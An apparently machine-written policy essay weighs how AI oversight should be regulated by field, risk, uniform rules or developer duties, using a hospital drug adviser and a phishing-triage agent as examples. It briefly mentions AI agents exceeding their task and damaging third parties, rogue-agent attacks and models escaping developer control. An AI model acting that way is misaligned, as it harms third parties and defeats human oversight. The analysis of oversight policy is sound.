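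Organizations that use AI in any field must also help their staff understand it, taking into account the staff's training and the people the system affects. The Omnibus weakened this duty. Organizations previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but now they have to support learning without having to guarantee any particular level. A hospital that buys a note-writer must help its clinicians understand the tool, but the Act does not require it to find out whether they can catch the tool's mistakes.

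## Should the field of use decide how much oversight AI gets?

The AI Act combines rules for products, uses and models. The question is less settled in the United States, where some people want each field's regulator to make the rules and others want one set of rules for every field. Still others would base the requirements on what a tool does and how much harm its mistakes cause, or put the main duties on the company that built the underlying model.

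Suppose a hospital runs two tools on the same LLM. One recommends drugs to physicians, and the other closes reported phishing emails that it classifies as harmless. The four approaches would treat them differently.

| Requirements depend on | Drug adviser | Phishing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The field | Medical rules apply | Few rules apply, unless health rules also cover hospital computers |
| Nothing, because they are uniform | Same tests and human review as the phishing agent | Same tests and human review as the drug adviser |
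| The function and the cost of an error | Strict if a wrong dose could do lasting harm | Strict if nobody looks at the emails it closes |
| The underlying model | The LLM's developer has duties, but the hospital may have none | As for the drug adviser |

### Rules by field

In 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold the makers and users of AI accountable. Its 2024 report cites supporters of all four approaches. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, wanted to rely on each sector's existing regulators and equip them to deal with AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote that accountability should depend on the business sector.

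Regulators in a field know what tends to go wrong there. A medical regulator would know that renewing a blood thinner without a recent test is riskier than renewing vitamin D, while a general AI agency might have to ask. NTIA accepted that finding and reducing risks in areas such as health and finance often takes knowledge of the field. But it also found that some regulators in these areas don't know enough about AI to write and apply good rules for it.

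Rules for different fields can also overlap or conflict. White reports in *Healthcare organizations tackle AI governance in fragmented regulatory environment* that conflicting obligations from different sector rules cause friction for organizations large and small. In its comments to NTIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) noted that many sectors already have their own rules and warned that poor coordination could produce a patchwork that holds back AI.

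In security operations, the bigger problem is that no regulator is clearly in charge. A security operations center (SOC) is a department found in hospitals, banks and power companies, not an industry with its own regulator. If the rules follow the buyer's industry, a vendor selling the same phishing agent might face banking rules with one customer, health rules with another and no rules with a third.

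Two tools in one field can also differ more than two tools in different fields. The accounting firm Ernst & Young told NTIA that uniform requirements might not be practical even within a single sector. The software trade group SIIA (2023) asked for sector-based oversight of high-risk systems, but it reasoned from consequences, arguing that a system that threatens legal rights or public safety needs stronger checks than a spam filter. But a phishing agent does much the same job as a spam filter, and its mistakes can let an intruder into a hospital's network.

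### One set of rules for every field

USTelecom, a trade group for broadband companies, told NTIA that people feel assured of protection when AI in every sector must meet the same expectations. The Future Society, a nonprofit, feared that without cross-sector rules, developers of general-purpose AI would compete by neglecting safety. Uniform rules would also cover the phishing agent, which rules for specific fields might miss.

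Companies often ask for AI rules to be consistent across states. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says that differing state requirements cost smaller businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is an argument for national rules, but not for identical rules in medicine and security. Congress could set one national standard for AI that advises on drugs and another for AI agents that deal with phishing.

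The main objection to uniform rules is that they don't suit every field. Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues told NTIA that AI has too many applications for a single set of rules, and compared it to medicines, which the FDA restricts in different ways. Suppose a law required a person to spend two minutes checking every AI decision. A physician could do that for a decision about a blood thinner. At the supercomputing center with at least 24,000 network alerts a day, the checks would take at least 800 hours of work daily, or 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If lawmakers relaxed the rule enough for the center to comply, the decision about the blood thinner might go unchecked.

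Few of the commenters NTIA cites seem to want identical rules. The software company Salesforce asked for strong consistency but accepted that some uses need different treatment. Another commenter, Guardian Assembly, proposed a "baseline plus" approach, in which every system meets some basic standard and riskier ones have extra obligations. NTIA favored this. A baseline for the hospital's two tools might include a record of what each one did, a way to report errors and a named person who has to respond. These requirements add little burden, and probably every tool in both fields should meet them.

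### What the tool does and what a mistake costs

Most commenters supported matching requirements to risk, and NTIA concluded that the requirements should depend on both a system's risks and its capabilities. The FDA's proposed grid applies a similar idea within medicine. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) tries to apply it in every field. The paper calls for sector-specific oversight, but its method never uses the sector to set the level of risk.

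They rate a system on two scales, influence and consequence, each from low to high. Influence is how much weight the AI's output carries compared with other evidence. Consequence combines how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone would detect the error in time. At the highest combined risk, a person keeps authority over the decision and the AI only supports it. At medium to medium-high risk, a person approves each output before it takes effect. At low to medium risk, the AI works by itself while people monitor it.

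Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend different levels of oversight within the same field. In medicine, they want active human involvement in clinical decision support, but only monitoring for software that schedules patients' appointments. In banking, they want less oversight for software that detects fraud than for software that approves loans.

The method leaves a lot to judgment, though. Medium risk falls into two of the bands, so it could mean either approval or monitoring. The paper is also inconsistent about loans. In one passage, a person should typically approve each credit decision, but a worked example puts loan approval in the highest band. Two regulators using the same grid could therefore disagree about the same product, and a vendor would have an incentive to argue for the lower rating.

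Rating the consequences also takes knowledge of the field. Kandikatla and Radeljić treat scheduling errors as minor because they are unlikely to harm patients directly. But a lost appointment could seriously harm someone waiting for a cancer test. A clinician is probably more likely than a general AI regulator to think of this.

One federal proposal sets requirements by function alone. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. These would apply to an agent that renews prescriptions and to one that blocks intruders. They would presumably also cover an agent that only sends appointment reminders, so oversight needs to depend on how much harm an error could cause as well as on function.

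### Duties on the model's developer

A flaw in the hospital's LLM could affect both of its tools and thousands of others, and the developer could fix it once for everyone. NTIA notes that developers make critical early decisions and know things that nobody else does. In the comments it collected, Microsoft supported licensing the makers of foundation models, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted certification before release. Some dangers also aren't specific to any field, such as a model's ability to find unknown software flaws, which is why developers already restrict access to some models.

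Voluntary restrictions may not last under competition. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports Senator Adam Schiff's argument that companies have too strong a profit motive and face a collective action problem. A company that slows down to be safer could fall behind the others.

The main federal bills of late 2026 take this approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

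| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside AI companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Models must meet government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent in a SOC went beyond its task and damaged a supplier's systems, the supplier could have a claim against the model's developer. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

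These bills would do little about ordinary mistakes in a clinic or SOC. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft behind the original FRONTIER Act did not directly cover most organizations that use AI. As introduced in July, the act covered only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would therefore not apply to a phishing agent built on a smaller model.

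A draft bill from Anthropic shows the difference in scale. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model whose bad drug advice seriously injured 200 patients would exceed the injury threshold but fall outside the bill because the harm came from none of these sources.

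Developers also can't control how a customer uses a model. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on the organizations that deploy AI, because those organizations make the most important decisions about its effects. In the phishing example, the hospital decides whether anyone reviews the emails the agent closes, and testing the LLM can't show what the hospital will decide.

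In comments on one proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that requiring tests before release will work only if the government's AI testing center has the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. It suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing, while the other two bills rely on outside organizations.

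Duties on AI developers could coexist with rules on AI use. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act would preserve state rules for the organizations and people who use AI.

### Field regulators with a central body

Google DeepMind proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model to NTIA. Regulators in each sector would oversee how organizations use AI, with guidance from a central agency such as NIST. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a stronger central body that would write basic safety rules for all AI and lend its experts to other agencies. NTIA reached a similar conclusion and thought a central body could give sector regulators technical and legal support.

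This arrangement deals well with regulators' lack of AI expertise. A medical regulator could ask the central body how to test an LLM for prompt injection and still decide which drugs are too risky to renew automatically. The central body could also notice when a medical tool and a security tool fail in the same way.

Having a central body support field regulators works less well in fields that have no regulator. For SOC tools, the central body would have to apply the rules itself, or Congress would have to give that job to an agency such as CISA.

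Congress also divides its work by field. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the broad package behind the FRONTIER Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it into 11 bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that after Democrats won both chambers in November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. Field-specific rules may therefore persist partly because they suit the legislators who write them.

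### When checking is worth the cost

Under any of these approaches, someone has to decide when a person should check the AI's work. Suppose a company's AI agent screens 1,000 reported emails, 200 of them malicious, with 80% precision and 80% recall. It flags 200 emails and clears the other 800, 40 of which are malicious. The company has to decide whether analysts should review those 800.

In the phishing trial reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), analysts caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails with the AI's verdict and 83% without AI. They raised false alarms on 14% of the correctly cleared emails with the verdict and 35% without AI. If the trial's times are in minutes, a harmless email took 1.8 minutes with the verdict and 2.4 without AI.

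| Review of the 800 cleared emails | Reviewers see the verdict | Reviewers don't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught, out of 40 | 22 | 33 |
| False alarms, out of 760 harmless emails | 106 | 266 |
| Hours of review | 25 | 32 |

Hiding the verdict prevents more misses, but it also produces two and a half times as many false alarms. Review pays when the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the reviewers' time plus the cost of the false alarms:

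catches × harm per miss > hours × cost per hour + false alarms × cost per false alarm.

Suppose an analyst costs $60 an hour and a false alarm costs $20, because an employee has to wait for a legitimate message. Reviewing with the verdict visible costs about $3,600, or roughly $170 per malicious email caught. Hiding the verdict costs another $3,600 and catches about 12 more, or roughly $310 for each extra catch. The company should let the agent close the emails if an average miss costs less than $170, review them with the verdict visible if it costs between $170 and $310, and review them with the verdict hidden if it costs more than $310.

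The trial's scoring, which gives four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless one, favors letting the agent close emails without review. Reviewers who see the agent's verdict gain 86 points from their catches and lose 106 to false alarms, so review would lower the score even before counting the reviewers' time. But this result depends on the four-to-one ratio. If one missed email in 1,000 leads to a break-in that costs $1 million, the average miss costs $1,000, or 50 times as much as a false alarm, and the company should review the emails and hide the agent's verdict from reviewers.

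The answer changes again if the agent improves. With 98% precision and recall, it would still clear 800 emails, but only four would be malicious. Reviewers who saw the verdict would catch about two of them for almost the same total cost, or roughly $1,700 per email caught. The company should then stop reviewing every cleared email, even though each miss would be as harmful as before. It would still need to check a sample to know that the agent was right 98% of the time.

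These figures are rough because Bono made the planted misses from only ten malicious emails, and each analyst saw just one. Malicious emails were also four times as common in the analysts' queues as among the 800, so real reviewers might catch fewer.

### When a miss injures a patient

Now suppose the 1,000 items are messages from patients, 200 of them about urgent problems, and the software wrongly marks 40 of those as routine. Assume clinicians catch its mistakes at the same rates as the analysts, although nobody has shown this. A clinician's time costs $180 an hour, and a false alarm costs $300 for an unnecessary urgent appointment and tests. If one missed case in 20 ends in a permanent injury, valued at $1 million, the average miss costs $50,000.

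The clinic should review the messages with the software's verdict hidden, because each extra catch costs only about $4,200. If the software reached 98% precision and recall, an extra catch would cost about $44,000, which is still less than the harm it prevents, so the clinic should keep checking every message. At that accuracy, the security team should let the agent close emails.

The formula has no term for the field, so the clinic's answer depends entirely on how bad a miss would be. If the messages were about mild acne, the clinic could stop much sooner. If a missed email could shut down a hospital's laboratory, the security team should continue for much longer.

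False alarms can also injure patients by leading to unnecessary tests. Hiding the verdict adds about 14 false alarms for every extra case caught. If more than about one unnecessary test in 275 caused an equally serious injury, hiding the verdict would do more harm than good. Clinics that offer scans or biopsies after a false alarm would need to know how often those tests cause such injuries before deciding whether to hide the verdict.

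The formula also doesn't account for the fact that the clinic pays the reviewers but the patient suffers the injury. Suppose injured patients recover a tenth of their losses from the clinic on average, so a miss costs the clinic $5,000. With the more accurate software, each catch would cost about $17,500 even if reviewers saw the verdict. The clinic would save money by ending the review, but its patients would lose far more than it saved. A company that holds other people's data has a similar incentive. An organization that counts only its own losses will do too few reviews, which is a good reason for the law to require some.

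The formula also leaves out consent. A patient might reasonably object to software alone deciding that a message can wait, even if the software is usually right. Patients who are told could ask for a person or go elsewhere, though those with only one clinic nearby have little choice. Pricing a permanent injury at $1 million also implies that enough savings could make up for it, which the injured person may not accept.

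### Tools from both fields on one grid

The table sorts tools by autonomy and by the possible consequences of an error. Most of the tools come from the trials and pilots described earlier, and the others are simple invented examples.

| What the tool does | An error is usually minor or easy to undo | An error can do serious or lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts text for a person to check | Appointment letter; summary of the day's alerts | Visit note with drug doses; report on a suspected break-in |
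| Recommends, and a person decides | Reminder to complete a patient's history; advice to block one web address | AI Consult's red alert; the Companion's verdict on an alert |
| Decides how much human attention a case gets | Sorting of routine appointment requests; closing of duplicate alerts | Risk score that sends a mammogram to one radiologist or two; agent that closes phishing reports |
| Acts without approval | Prescription for an acne cream; suspension of a clerk's account for a few hours | Renewal of a blood thinner; isolation of a hospital's appointment server |

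Each cell lists a medical tool first and a security tool second. Prescribing an acne cream is more like suspending a clerk's account than like renewing a blood thinner, because someone can reverse a typical mistake with the cream or the account within days. For both, it makes sense to let the tool act and check a sample of its decisions afterward. A rule for "medical AI" would treat the cream and the blood thinner alike, and a rule for "security AI" would treat the account and the server alike.

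The grid doesn't show how many tools belong in each cell. Medical tools may be more common on the right, in which case the field would be a rough guide to risk. It could still help a regulator decide which products to look at first.

A tool's rating can also depend on its setting. Closing a phishing report matters less at a company where a stolen password is useless without a second proof of identity. A regulator would therefore need to rate the tool together with the safeguards around it, and rate it again if the customer removed them.

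### What the field still changes

If the field of use matters in its own right, two tools in the same cell should still need different oversight. The mammogram score and the phishing agent are a good pair to compare because both determine how much human attention a case gets, and a miss by either can be serious.

The clearest difference is that attackers try to deceive the phishing agent. If they learn which emails it closes, the 40 misses in the calculation could become 80 without any change to the agent. The agent therefore needs repeated tests by people trying to fool it. Similar tests would add much less for the mammogram score.

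But some people try to deceive medical tools too, such as patients who lie to a prescribing system to get a drug. White reports a warning that an attack by a rogue AI agent could do more harm in healthcare than in the recent breach of the technology company Hugging Face, because it could affect patient records and prescriptions. It would be more accurate to ask who could gain by deceiving a tool, and whether they can influence its input, than to ask which field it belongs to.

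Both fields have urgent and routine decisions, so speed is no reason to treat them differently. But grids of this kind have a weakness, because the most dangerous decisions sometimes have to be made too quickly for anyone to approve. Kandikatla and Radeljić say that an autonomous car's collision avoidance needs human confirmation or strict human authority, but a driver could not confirm an emergency stop in time. Oversight of such tools has to consist of limits set in advance, tests, and a review of what happened.

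Gaube and colleagues offer some support for judging tools across fields. They applied one template for planning oversight to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The questions were the same each time and covered the risks, the people in charge and what they could do to intervene. Answering them well still required people who knew the work. This suggests that a central body could write the questions but would need people in each field to help answer them.

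Feedback on errors differs more between the fields, though medicine doesn't always have the worse or better of it. A missed cancer can take years to appear, while a stolen password might cause visible damage the same day. But hospital records let researchers connect a later diagnosis with an earlier scan, whereas a SOC may have no such record of the attacks it missed. A SOC can test its agent with fake phishing emails, but a hospital has no equivalent way to test a scanner on patients. Measuring how many real cases a tool misses therefore requires patient follow-up in medicine and staged attacks in security.

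Professional duty is the hardest difference between the two fields to put on a grid. A physician owes a duty to each patient and answers to a licensing board as well as an employer. A security analyst usually has no license and answers mainly to the employer. If a manager tells both to approve AI decisions faster than they can read them, the physician has a professional reason to refuse and somewhere to report the problem, but the analyst may have neither.

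That difference could justify giving the physician more freedom to decide when to check the AI, but it does not justify weaker oversight in the SOC. If the hospital's phishing agent misses an email and attackers publish patient records, those patients have never met the analyst and cannot complain to a licensing board. Legally requiring the hospital to staff and test its oversight would protect them better than placing a duty on the analyst, who can't set the number of emails or the time allowed for each.
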